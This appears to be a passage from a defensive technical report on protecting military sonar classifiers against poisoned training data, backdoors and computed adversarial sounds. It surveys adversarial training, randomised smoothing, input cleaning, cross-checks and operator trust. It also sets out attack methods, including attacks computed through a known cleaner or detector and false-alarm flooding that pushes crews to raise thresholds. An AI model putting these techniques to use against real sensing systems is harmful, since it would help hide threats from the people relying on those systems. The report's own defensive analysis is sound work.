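If a model update is faulty, the quickest remedy is to reload the previous version. This is easy when sonar models are smaller than a megabyte, because an aircraft could carry a hundred of them. The crew needs a rule for when to reload an older model, because an intruder could otherwise install one that is validly signed but has a known weakness. Each model should carry a signed version number, and the aircraft should accept an older version only with a separate, signed order.

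Rolling back to an earlier model does not help if that model was also poisoned. A backdoor can remain dormant through many releases, so engineers have to find out when the bad recordings came in. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a wrong answer back to the training examples responsible. If a good ledger shows where recordings came from and when, engineers can then remove everything from the same source and retrain from a point before it arrived. Otherwise, they may have to distrust the whole collection.

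Defenders first have to notice that something is wrong. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes in performance probably mean the data have drifted, while abrupt ones more likely mean an attack. This is weak guidance for sonar, because performance can drop abruptly when a helicopter flies into different water, and a patient attacker can act gradually by adding a few false labels at a time.

Hershkovitz argues that organisations should assume some poisoning will succeed and plan how to work when they doubt their data. For a sonar crew, that could mean a fixed procedure for switching off the classifier and going back to reading the spectrogram, with each operator monitoring fewer buoys.

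### Five minutes at sea

SensorMAX can retrain in less than five minutes, which is long enough for some of these controls. Checking signatures and hashes takes a fraction of a second. A computer that classifies 100 clips a second can test the new model on 300 stored clips in three seconds and compare its answers with the old model's. The software can mix new recordings with old ones to reduce the effect of a few bad labels, and it can limit how many new recordings come from one contact.

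Other controls are poorly suited to a crew that wants to train the model on recordings it has just made of a new submarine. A second analyst may need hours, or evidence that only a ground station has. A screening program has no trusted recordings of the new submarine for comparison, and there are no independent recordings to test the model on, because the crew's are the only ones. The stored test can show that the model still recognises old submarines, but not that it has learned to recognise the new one.

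Frequent updates also make the tests less reliable. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake. If 20 such models were each tested on 300 new recordings, the chance of at least one passing would be 63%. Reusing the same 300 recordings is no better, since engineers would gradually select models that happen to do well on them.

The argument for updating models quickly is that a late update may be worthless. A submarine moving at 10 knots covers about 440 kilometres in a day, so it could be far outside the search area by the time a ground station approves the update. If the model cannot learn a changed signature, any submarine could also easily disguise itself by changing its signature. The risk of waiting is certain and immediate, whereas nobody has publicly shown an attack on a sonar model through retraining at sea.

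The argument for waiting is that a bad update sent to every helicopter affects all of them until someone notices, whereas one missed submarine affects only one search. An adversary who knows that crews retrain on unfamiliar sounds can also choose what they hear. Attackers exploited the same weakness in Gmail and VirusTotal. NSA says that verification and validation are necessary each time new data enter a model, and makes no exception for urgent updates.

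A navy could get much of the benefit of both by running the crew's new model beside the approved one for the rest of the mission. The new model could add reports but not remove any that the approved model makes. A false label could then cause false alarms, but it could not hide a submarine that the approved model recognises. After the mission, the ground station would check the recordings before any other aircraft used them.

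This arrangement can increase false alarms. If each model raises a false alarm on 1% of clips, the two together could do so on up to 2%. The arrangement also cannot help a crew whose approved model keeps mistaking local shrimp or fishing boats for submarines, because fixing that means letting the new model remove reports. An attacker would most like to corrupt that kind of update, and it is less urgent than learning to recognise a new submarine, so it makes sense for it to wait for the full checks.

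## Classifiers that resist altered inputs

Signed files and careful labelling do not stop an attacker who alters only the model's inputs. Engineers can make the classifier harder to fool by training it on inputs altered by attacks, or by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of each input. They can also clean the input before classifying it, or try to detect alterations. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from photographs and radio signals. Researchers have tested a few on sonar images of the seabed, but the only public tests on ship noise seem to be the changes of feature and scaling that Feng and colleagues tried.

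### Training on attacked examples

Ordinary training minimises the average error on recordings as they are. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each recording that an attacker could make within a set limit:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where |δ| ≤ ε for every value

Here δ is the change to the spectrogram and ε is the most that any single value may change. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the engineer's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers run a few steps of PGD on each training example and use the worst change it finds. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) weight the original and attacked examples equally so that the model keeps its accuracy on normal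 inputs.

The linear classifier from the earlier example shows how adversarial training changes a model. It had 1,000 weak cues, each with a weight of about 0.01, and changing them all by 0.1 moved the score by 1.0. Suppose the model also gives one strong tone a weight of 0.5. Changing the tone's value by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.05. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the small weights and makes the model rely more on the tone. This makes the classifier harder to fool, but gives it less evidence for detecting a quiet submarine with no strong tone. If sonar classifiers behave like this, they would lose accuracy mainly on the submarines that are hardest to find.

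#### Cost in time and accuracy

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Training therefore takes roughly four times as long with the three steps Zhang and colleagues use, and would take eleven times as long with ten. SensorMAX's five minutes of retraining would become 20 or 55 minutes if computation takes up all of that time.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by varying amounts. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a study of cameras on ships, added 197 adversarial patches to the training data, about 10% of the total, and normal accuracy fell only slightly. The loss was probably much larger in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), which tested classifiers that identify how a radio transmitter encodes its signal. Its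 figures imply that an adversarially trained classifier got about 63.5% of unaltered signals right. The same classifier without that training reached 80.39%, even after a cleaning step that removes some detail from the signals, so adversarial training seems to have lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points or more.

Small models also gain less from it. Zhang and colleagues trained a radio classifier with 801,675 parameters and a compact one with 230,699. When the perturbation had a tenth of the power of the background noise, the large model classified 63.1% of attacked signals correctly and the compact one 50.79%. At four bytes per parameter, the compact model takes up 0.92 megabytes, close to Lockheed Martin's stated size for a SensorMAX classifier. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the difference in accuracy by training the compact model to attend to the same parts of a signal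 as the large one. A navy could do similar training ashore and send only the compact model to the aircraft.

#### Protection against the wrong attack

Adversarial training works best against the kind of attack used in training. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained against PGD fell to 30.16% accuracy under the strongest setting of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), another radio study, compared four attacks for generating training examples and found that PGD gave the highest average accuracy. PGD may therefore be a sensible default, although training on it can leave a classifier vulnerable to other attacks.

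*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) describes an attack that adds simulated reflecting objects to a radar image, following a physical model of how objects scatter radio waves. A classifier trained against ordinary PGD could not withstand the attack, but training on the simulated objects helped. By analogy, a sonar classifier trained against spectrogram changes that don't follow a physical model might remain vulnerable to sound from an underwater loudspeaker. Engineers would need to simulate that sound, its path through the water and the signal processing, then train the classifier on the result.

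### A guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does, within limits. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, so the vote can only change gradually. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out how far an attacker would have to move the input before the majority could change. With two classes, the answer is safe within the radius

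R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it gives 2.33, so noise of 0.25 guarantees the answer within a radius of about 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between the classes. If 99% of the copies fall on one side, the centre of the cloud is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. An attacker must move the centre that far to produce a tie, and no other shape of boundary allows a shorter move.

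The system has to estimate p from a sample of copies. By the same arithmetic as for 300 clean tests, if 300 copies all get the same answer, p is at least about 0.99 with 95% confidence. A crew with eight sonobuoys and five-second clips would need 480 classifications a second, which a small model on an aircraft's computer could probably manage. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* gives 50 to 500 milliseconds for one pass through a convolutional network on a small embedded processor. At that speed a sensor on the seabed could not keep up, because 300 copies of a single clip would take between 15 seconds and two and a half minutes.

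#### What a radius of 0.58 covers

The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The table applies this to a spectrogram of 512 frequencies by 128 time windows, again with a standard deviation of 10 decibels, which counts as one unit.

| Change to the spectrogram | Distance | Within the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 decibels in a single value | 0.58 | Just |
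| 0.5 decibels along one steady tone | About 0.58 | Just |
| 0.02 decibels in every value | About 0.58 | Just |
| 0.6 decibels in every value, as in an FGSM attack with a step of 0.06 | 15.4 | No |
| 6 decibels in 1% of the values | 15.4 | No |
| A steady tone 20 decibels weaker | 22.6 | No |

The guarantee covers only changes that hardly matter. Extending it to a distance of 15.4 with the same 99% vote would require noise with a standard deviation of 66 decibels, and no classifier could recognise a ship through that much noise.

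The distance between the original and altered spectrograms is also a poor measure of what an attacker does in the sea. A weak sound can greatly alter the quiet parts of a spectrogram, so an attacker can produce a large distance with little effort. A change in the water can do the same with no attacker present.

Adding the noise to the recorded sound, before the spectrogram, would fit the physics better because the distance would then depend on the energy of the attacker's sound when it reaches the hydrophone, whatever path it took. But the guarantee would still cover only weak sounds. A five-second clip at 8,000 samples a second has 40,000 samples. If their standard deviation is 1, a radius of 0.58 covers only added sound at least 51 decibels weaker than the recording. In one example from the simulation by Bassett and colleagues, the interfering sound was 20 decibels weaker than the submarine's.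 Guaranteeing an answer against interference that strong would require noise about 19 decibels louder than the recording.

A smoothed classifier may well resist larger changes than it can guarantee against, since the certified radius is only the minimum change it resists. Adding noise during training and use might therefore help even where the certified radius is too small to be much use.

Verification software offers another kind of proof by calculating bounds on a network's output for every input within a chosen limit. In their review of sonar-based deep learning, Aubard and colleagues report that these tools mainly handle classification and struggle with large networks. A sonar classifier of less than a megabyte might be small enough for them. The proof would still apply only within the chosen limit, which would have to reflect conditions at sea.

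### Cleaning and screening the input

A cleaning program tries to remove the attacker's change before the input reaches the classifier. Cleaning already helps against ordinary noise. In *Can Optical Denoising Clean Sonar Images?* (2025), combining several cleaning methods raised a detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, by 9.3 points on raw sonar images. The gain was 22.8 points when the detector also had to mark each object's outline closely. Individual methods worked unevenly because each suited particular kinds of noise. The study did not test cleaning against attacks.

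To remove attacks from radio signals, Liu and colleagues mixed clean signals with random noise in varying proportions and trained a network to recover the originals. The network then cleans an attacked signal as if it were slightly noisy. A setting between 0 and 1 specifies how clean the signal is assumed to be, so a lower value means stronger cleaning. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after cleaning, for 24 types of radio signal. PGD and AutoAttack (a set of four attacks) could change each signal value by up to 0.1. The last column is for an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed to find very small changes.

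| Cleaning | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (0.900) | 80.39% | 37.89% | 49.30% | 70.67% |
| Medium (0.850) | 70.00% | 42.30% | 46.73% | 61.25% |
| Strong (0.700) | 37.69% | 38.97% | 32.33% | 36.33% |

Strong cleaning removes so much of the signal that the attack makes little difference. In sonar, a cleaner might similarly remove the faint tones of a quiet submarine, because these tones, like faint perturbations, are small deviations from the patterns the cleaner has learned.

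At the medium setting, cleaning beat adversarial training on unaltered signals and against all the attacks in the comparison. Training the cleaner took 1.21 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training. A cleaner can protect an existing classifier without retraining it, although the system then has to run an extra network on every input.

Detectors leave the input unchanged and raise a warning if it appears to have been altered. Some are networks trained to recognise attacked inputs, as in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense*. Others compare the classifier's outputs before and after the input is cleaned, and flag the input if they differ. A warning can prompt a sonar crew to check the spectrogram themselves, but this is useful only if most warnings are real. If an attacker has altered one clip in 1,000, a detector that catches 95% of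 altered clips and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 95 altered clips and 1,998 ordinary ones in every 100,000, so about 95% of its warnings will be false.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Many defences look strong because researchers computed the attack against the classifier alone and then switched the defence on. An attacker who knows about a cleaner D can include it in the calculation:

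maximise L(f_θ(D(x + δ)), y), where |δ| ≤ ε for every value

The attacker searches for a change that still misleads the classifier after cleaning. If there is a detector, the attacker adds a second term to the search objective that rewards keeping the detector's warning score low. If the cleaner includes a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation. If the cleaner adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

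Such tests have overturned many published results on photographs. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples with attacks designed for those methods. A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients hard to use. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

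Liu and colleagues describe no attack computed through their cleaner, so the reported accuracies show how it performs against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Their results suggest that testing an attack computed through the cleaner would matter. AutoAttack should be harder to withstand than plain PGD within the same limit, yet it did less damage at the medium setting. This could happen if AutoAttack found changes that only just fooled the unprotected classifier, which the cleaner then removed easily.

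*Trans-defense* (2025), which compares an image cleaner with adversarial training, reports a similarly odd result. On small colour photographs, the adversarially trained classifier scored 61.71% under the one-step FGSM attack and 64.81% under the many-step PGD attack. If both attacks could alter the images by the same amount, PGD should have lowered the score at least as much as FGSM, so the PGD attack was probably too weak or the settings differed. A navy that saw this pattern in its own tests should try a stronger attack before trusting the defence.

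Keeping a cleaner secret helps, but files from undersea programmes can leak, as the 2018 contractor breach shows. An attacker with similar recordings could also build a substitute cleaner, and could do so quickly, since Liu and colleagues trained theirs in little more than an hour. Testers inside the navy should therefore have the complete defence, including its settings, and enough time to attack it.

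### Defences tried on sonar

The largest reported gain is in normal performance, not resistance to attack. *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* reports that mean average precision (average precision averaged over the classes) rose by 8.9 points, from 81.7% to 90.6%, on the ordinary test images, with no added noise and no attacker. In their review, Aubard and colleagues describe this as an 8.9% improvement in robustness.

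The method places a small network inside an object detector. During training, this network sets the strength of a random disturbance added to the detector's internal values, using a statistical model of the speckle that echoes leave in sonar images. A second component adds noise nearer the input. Engineers remove both after training, so the finished detector runs no slower. In tests with the highest level of added speckle, the standard detector's score fell to 29.2%, while the new one still scored 87.3%.

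That is strong evidence of resistance to random speckle, at least on this collection. The paper calls the speckle a "noise attack", but the speckle was random, not computed to fool the detector. As the linear example showed, a computed change can be far more effective than random noise of the same size. The data are also limited. The researchers collected 216 images of shipwrecks, crashed aircraft and bodies from photo-sharing websites and cut each into 25 overlapping crops, so the 1,200 test images come from only 48 originals.

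Aubard and colleagues did use computed attacks in *ROSAR*. They compressed a large detector into a smaller one and retrained it on images altered with PGD. In the abstract, they report a robustness gain of up to 1.85%.

Some sonar papers use "adversarial" to describe training in which one part of a network works against another, with no attacker involved. In *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024), Xie, Xu and colleagues train a network to recognise ships while one of its branches tries to estimate the distance to the ship, the depth of the water or the wind speed. The shared layers are trained to discard information that this branch could use, so that the predicted class depends less on these conditions.

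The method reached 80.95% on 12 classes from ShipsEar. It may help a detector cope with changing conditions, but the recordings covered only a narrow range. Of the 90 recordings, 65 were made within 50 metres of the ship and only one beyond 200 metres. A submarine detector would need the same resistance at distances of kilometres, as well as separate tests against computed attacks.

### Do standard defences fail under water?

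*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* claims that defences developed for use on land "often fail" under water. It gives three reasons but cites no experiments to support them, so the claim is a reasoned prediction about sonar.

One reason is that adversarial training needs realistic examples of attacks, which are hard to generate for underwater sound. The radar result supports the need for realism. But Bassett and colleagues computed such sounds for a simple simulated sea, and engineers could train classifiers on similar ones. The review also recommends research on attacks that obey the physics of underwater sound. Until someone trains a ship-noise classifier on such attacks, we won't know whether this defence works.

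The objection to certified defences, which assume a limit on how much an attacker changes the input, is stronger. The radius calculation supports it, since ordinary changes in the sea easily exceed what smoothing can guarantee. The guarantee still holds within its stated limit, and might cover an intruder who makes tiny digital changes, but it is too narrow for the sea.

The review's remaining reason is that detectors look for unusual statistics, but the statistics of the sea keep changing. This is plausible, and measurements of how natural changes affect sonar models support it better than the review does.

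### When the sea looks like an attacker

Aubard and colleagues' review discusses a pipeline-inspection dataset on which a model's average precision fell from 98% on its training data to 15% on sonar images taken at the same place on another date and at another altitude, a drop that few deliberate attacks exceed. Overfitting may explain part of it, because models usually score well on their training data, but the pipeline and its shadow also differed in size between the two sets of images.

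Passive sonar shows a smaller drop. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) discusses recordings from the Strait of Georgia in Canada, grouped by whether the ship was within two, three or four kilometres of the hydrophone. An earlier model scored 93% to 95% when researchers trained and tested it on one group at a time, and 84.13% when they mixed the groups, an average drop of about ten points. It mistook 14% of background clips for tugs and 6% of tug clips for background, the same errors an attacker would want.

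These recordings come from a single strait, so the drop reflects a change in distance, not a change of site. At a new site, the seabed, water layers and local traffic would also differ, and the drop could be larger. Published figures for a change of site would be more useful to a navy than another test on mixed recordings from one place.

Better models can recover much of the loss. Elsborg and colleagues trained a network to learn frequency filters from the raw sound and also gave it measurements such as temperature and salinity. Accuracy on the mixed recordings rose to 96.63%, and the network misclassified only 2.2% of background clips as tugs. For the most distant ships, only the lowest few of the 96 filters still reliably separated tugs from background. However, the added measurements give an attacker who can falsify temperature readings another way to influence the result.

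Natural changes can hide an attack because the crew already expects the classifier's output to vary. As a submarine moves away, its tones fade and the classifier reports it less often. An attack that successfully hid a nearby submarine would produce the same sequence on the screen. Slow changes can also hide an attack. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* describes accuracy on unattended sensors falling from 95% to 78% in six months as calibration drifts and marine growth covers the equipment. An attack that lowered accuracy by another two or three percentage points would be very hard to notice.

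The reverse mistake, flagging ordinary clips as altered, is also likely. Suppose a detector of altered inputs flags 2% of ordinary clips in the water where engineers set it up, and 20% after the helicopter crosses a boundary between warm and cold water. With eight sonobuoys, warnings would rise from about 115 an hour to more than 1,100. The crew might conclude that they were under attack, but more probably they would switch the detector off.

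Engineers could recalibrate the detector on an hour of local sound before relying on it. That would adapt it to the new waters, but if an attacker were already transmitting during that hour, the detector would learn to treat the attack as normal background sound.

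## Cross-checks by other sensors, human operators and independent tests

A crew that suspects a false result can check the classifier's answer against another sensor, a different model, older signal processing or a simple calculation of how a submarine moves. The check helps only if the attack has not affected the classifier and the other source in the same way.

### One flaw in two sensors

Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of submarines. If their errors are independent, both miss the same submarine in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If one shared flaw causes all the errors, both miss 10%, and the second sensor adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and the chance that both miss is

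p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each sensor and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5% of submarines. A navy that assumed independence would expect 10 misses in 1,000 encounters and get 55.

Using eight sonobuoys protects the crew against a broken or forged buoy, but if all eight feed one classifier, a backdoor in that classifier affects the results from all of them. A second classifier with a different design might resist a perturbation computed for the first, but if engineers trained both on the same mislabelled recordings, both may have learned the same mistake.

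Conventional signal processing avoids that problem because it does not learn from labels. A tone detector reports any frequency whose energy stays well above its neighbours for a minute or so. It cannot tell a submarine's pump from a trawler's, so on its own it would raise far too many alarms. But the weak computed sounds that Bassett and colleagues simulated leave a submarine's tones in place for it to detect. If the detector reports a strong steady tone, radar shows no ship nearby and the classifier labels the sound "background", an operator should check the spectrogram.

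Sensors can share a flaw in supporting equipment that is easy to overlook. In one of Wright's experiments, electromagnetic interference aimed at a ship's heading sensor made the radar picture jitter and swing wildly. Radars from different manufacturers behaved similarly, so adding a second make would not have provided an independent check. Several sonobuoys could likewise depend on the same GPS signal or the same receiver aboard the aircraft.

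A sensor that does not use sound should share fewer flaws with sonar. David Stupples, a professor at City St George's, University of London, gives as examples magnetometers, which measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites used to look for ripples on the surface. Existing magnetic detectors work only at low altitude and short range. Stupples expects quantum versions to have a theoretical range of tens of kilometres, but Sanchez doubts that such sensors overcome the limits on detection.

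A sensor needs less range to check a contact than to search for one, so once sonar has given a position, an aircraft can fly over it with a short-range magnetic detector. A small decoy contains much less steel than a submarine, so it should produce very little signal unless its designers added a magnetic source. However, the absence of a signal is weak evidence against a submarine, because a deep one may be out of range. The magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so only an eighth of it remains at twice the distance.

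| Cross-check | What it can expose | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| More buoys, same classifier | One broken or forged buoy | A backdoor or other flaw in the classifier |
| Different classifier, same training data | A perturbation computed for one model | Poisoned labels |
| Conventional tone detector | A weak computed sound that leaves the tones intact | Masking noise or a good decoy |
| Magnetic detector | A loudspeaker or small decoy | A decoy with a magnetic source |
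| Bearing, speed, depth and sound loss | Crudely forged or replayed contacts | A real moving decoy, or a slow drift |

### Checks against physics

A forged contact has to move and sound like a real vessel. A contact that appears to move 10 kilometres in five minutes has averaged 33 metres a second, or 65 knots, which is far too fast for a submarine. If a contact is reported at a depth of 200 metres where the chart shows 120 metres of water, either the report or the chart is wrong.

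Movement changes the pitch of a tone as well. For a vessel that approaches at speed v, a tone of frequency f arrives higher by approximately

Δf = f · v/c

If sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres a second, a 300-hertz tone from a vessel approaching at five metres a second arrives at 301 hertz, then drops to 299 hertz when the vessel moves away at the same speed. A four-second window can resolve that difference. If the track shows a vessel passing by but the tone never changes, the sound may come from a stationary loudspeaker, or someone may have forged the track.

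The sound should get louder too as its source approaches, by about 9.5 decibels in open water when the distance falls from three kilometres to one. This check is weaker because a thermocline can easily change the level by more than that, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for such variation will also accept many forgeries.

A crew could expose a replayed recording of empty sea by dropping a small sound source and checking which buoys record it. A live buoy three kilometres away should pick up the sound two seconds later, while an earlier recording won't contain it. However, the submarine also hears the sound.

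Bearings are harder to interpret because a slowly changing bearing can come from either a distant contact or a close vessel on a parallel course at the same speed. A vessel that crosses the line of sight at five metres a second changes bearing by about 17 degrees a minute at one kilometre, but only 1.7 degrees a minute at ten. According to a Naval Submarine League article on submarine expertise, non-experts often assume that a contact with a slowly changing bearing is distant unless it lies directly ahead. Experts keep moving between the plots, the fire-control consoles and the sonar to test other explanations. Software that checks only one explanation would make the same mistake as the non-experts.

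Physical checks work better against false contacts than against missed submarines, because there must be a contact before its movement can be checked. They also fail when the false contact is a real object, such as a decoy vehicle moving at five knots, because its speed, depth and change of pitch are plausible. The slow clock error that drags a track away from its submarine also passes these checks.

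### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 sound segments a day, roughly one every nine seconds, and one of them contains a submarine. The detector reports submarines 90% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it produces

true alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

With 0.9 correct alarms expected for every 100 false ones, the chance that any given alarm is right is about 0.9%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, there are about 500 false alarms and the chance falls to 0.18%. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, 100 daily alarms take an operator five hours, and 500 take 25 hours.

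Assuming only one submarine segment a day is harsh. A submarine that stays in range for ten minutes would fill about 70 segments, and a tracker could use the repetition to separate it from random errors. Repetition helps less against a fishing boat that resembles a submarine, since the boat also sets off the alarm repeatedly.

Alarms from independent detectors quickly raise the odds that a submarine is present. If a detector raises an alarm for 90% of segments with a submarine and 1% of those without, each alarm multiplies the odds by 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and one alarm raises them to about 1 to 111, or a 0.9% chance. A second alarm for the same segment, from an independent detector with the same error rates, raises the chance to 45%, and a third raises it to 99%. If the detectors share the flaw that caused the first alarm, the second and third alarms add no evidence and the chance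 stays below 1%.

#### How false alarms can hide a submarine

An attacker can make a submarine harder to detect without hiding its sound, by causing false alarms that lead the crew to raise the alarm threshold. Suppose the classifier's scores follow a bell curve for background noise and another, centred on a higher score, for submarines. The attacker plays sounds that raise all the background scores by 0.68 standard deviations, which increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The crew raise the threshold by the same amount to return to the original 100 alarms a day. The chance of detecting the submarine then falls from 90% to 73%. For a quieter submarine, it falls from 50% to 25%.

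Leaving the threshold unchanged could be worse. If the crew have time to check only 100 of the 500 alarms and pick them at random, each genuine alarm has a one-in-five chance of being checked, and detection falls to 18%. They would do better to check the 100 alarms with the highest scores, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. If most of the false alarms come from one buoy, they can raise the threshold for that buoy alone and lose far fewer detections.

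A sudden rise in alarms is also risky for the attacker, because the crew may realize that something is happening in that area, unless they attribute the alarms to snapping shrimp or a new fishing fleet.

### Operators who trust too much and too little

Two sonar experiments have measured how people use such alarms. Both used images of the seabed rather than the sounds and spectrograms of passive sonar, but the operators similarly had to decide whether to believe the software.

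Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty American military personnel trained to search sonar scans. The participants looked for objects that the researchers had inserted. In some sessions, software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle. The software made mistakes at rates modelled on fielded systems, which are secret.

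The software did not help participants find more targets. Rested participants found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it. They accepted about 27% of its false cues and rejected about 22% of its correct ones, so the same group relied on it both too much and too little. Each scan held only five main targets, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

If those rates held in the daily-alarm example, a quick human review might achieve little. The operator would accept about 27 of the 100 false alarms and 78% of the genuine ones, so 2.6% of accepted alarms would be genuine, up from 0.9% before review. This estimate is rough because the rates come from a different task, and a sonar crew that can listen for several minutes may do much better.

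The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions. Their hit rate with the software barely changed and was 78.3% in the last session, but their trust in the software declined and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate. Nobody did the task without the software at night, so the experiment does not show whether the software kept the hit rate steady.

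#### Telling people about the errors

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports the other sonar experiment, in which 70 students looked for mines in sonar images with and without help from software. The software was right in 83% of images throughout, but its false-alarm rate was 12% in one block and 24% in another. After some practice, the students were right 84% of the time without help, 81% with the software at the lower false-alarm rate and 82% with it at the higher rate. They were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the software at the higher rate than without help.

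The researchers told half the students which false-alarm rate to expect. These students trusted the software more and were about equally ready to report a mine in both blocks. The uninformed students reported mines more readily when the software raised more false alarms. Telling operators the error rate takes little effort and seems worthwhile, but it assumes that the rate is known, and an attack may make the figure in the manual wrong.

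Neither experiment reproduces the rarity of submarines. Half of the images that Knocton and colleagues used contained a mine, so 87% of alarms from the low-alarm version were right, as were 79% from the other version. People comply less with alarms when this share, called the positive predictive value, is low, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. If fewer than 1% of alarms were right, the effect could be much stronger than it was for the students.

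#### Which errors do the most damage

Research outside sonar suggests that obvious errors are especially harmful. Smith and colleagues describe work by Madhavan and others in which people lost trust in an aid that failed on easy targets, even though it was perfect on hard ones. An attacker might therefore want a classifier to call a familiar ferry a submarine, because every operator would recognise the mistake. In luggage screening, however, Chavaillaz and colleagues found that people detected threats more accurately when false alarms marked objects that looked nothing like a threat. Rejecting such obvious false alarms may keep people alert for a while.

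A system's average reliability can also mislead its operators. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* tested 98 students on a simulated submarine periscope. The software's advice was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog, so it was right half the time overall. Someone who learned only the average would distrust it in clear weather and believe it too often in fog. A sonar classifier under attack may be just as uneven, performing normally on tankers but always failing on one particular submarine.

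### The case for human review, and what a reviewer never sees

A trained operator is a useful check on a classifier because the two fail in different ways. A weak computed sound that fools the network may not fool the operator, who may also know that a friendly boat is exercising nearby. But Wright warns that people who have studied sensor theory but have little practice may not recognise a degraded sensor.

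The operator's judgement is only partly independent of the model's if both work from the same spectrogram. Suppose a submarine is initially as likely to be present as absent, and a faint tone raises the odds of its presence to 9 to 1. The operator and the model both reach those odds from the same tone. An operator who treats the two results as separate evidence multiplies them to get 81 to 1 and feels about 99% sure, when the evidence supports only 90%.

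*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses this mistake mathematically and finds that training the AI to supply what the person lacks can make the team more accurate, even if the AI itself gets no better. When the person and the AI rely on overlapping information, a little distrust can also protect the team. For sonar, the finding about training would favour a model that looks for patterns people cannot see. But an operator could not then confirm its reports by looking at the screen, so the navy would need another way to check them.

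A more serious limit arises when the operator reviews only the model's alarms. If the model misses 10% of submarines, the team misses at least 10%, however skilled the operator is. If the operator also rejects 10% of the genuine alarms, detection falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This review removes false alarms but cannot recover a submarine that an attacker has hidden from the model.

Random checks of the discarded segments would help. Suppose an operator examines 1% of them, or about 100 a day, and recognises a submarine half the time. The operator then has a 0.5% chance of finding a submarine in any one segment, but a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of finding one that stays in range for 200 segments. A submarine that passes in two minutes would probably still go undetected.

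People also struggle to search for rare targets. Smith and colleagues cite research in which searchers gave up sooner when targets were uncommon, or stopped after finding one. A navy could insert recordings of known submarines into the live data, as both seabed experiments did with artificial targets, and measure how often the model and the crew report them. The system would have to remove these test contacts before anyone launched a helicopter in response to them.

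### When the crew stop trusting the model

Naval writers want crews to trust AI enough to use it and still be able to work without it. *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, an article from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), argues that AI can help with threat detection only if operators trust its outputs. It also recommends training operators to recognise the AI's weaknesses.

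John Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, published in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* section in July 2026, is more concerned with what happens when the AI becomes unavailable. An XO is a ship's executive officer, who is responsible for training the crew. Babick is a retired naval officer who has worked on putting AI aboard ships and is employed by EdgeRunner, so he has a professional interest in the adoption of AI.

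Babick wants AI to run aboard the ship without a network connection, show the data behind each recommendation and state how uncertain it is. He warns of a "dependency trap", in which sailors gradually lose the ability to work without the software. He argues that sailors lost the skill of navigating by the stars this way when they came to rely on satellite navigation, and that the Navy is still recovering it. He wants executive officers to ask what manual process remains if the system fails, whether the crew can use it, and whether the crew now depends on the tool for knowledge it used to have. His examples are mostly about maintenance, reports and damage control, but the questions apply equally to sonar.

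His demand that AI fail loudly is harder to meet. A classifier that misses a submarine keeps outputting "background", so its failure is harder to notice than a crash. The system could test itself by classifying a stored submarine recording every hour and sounding an alarm if the result is wrong. That would catch a corrupted file or a bad update, but not a backdoor.

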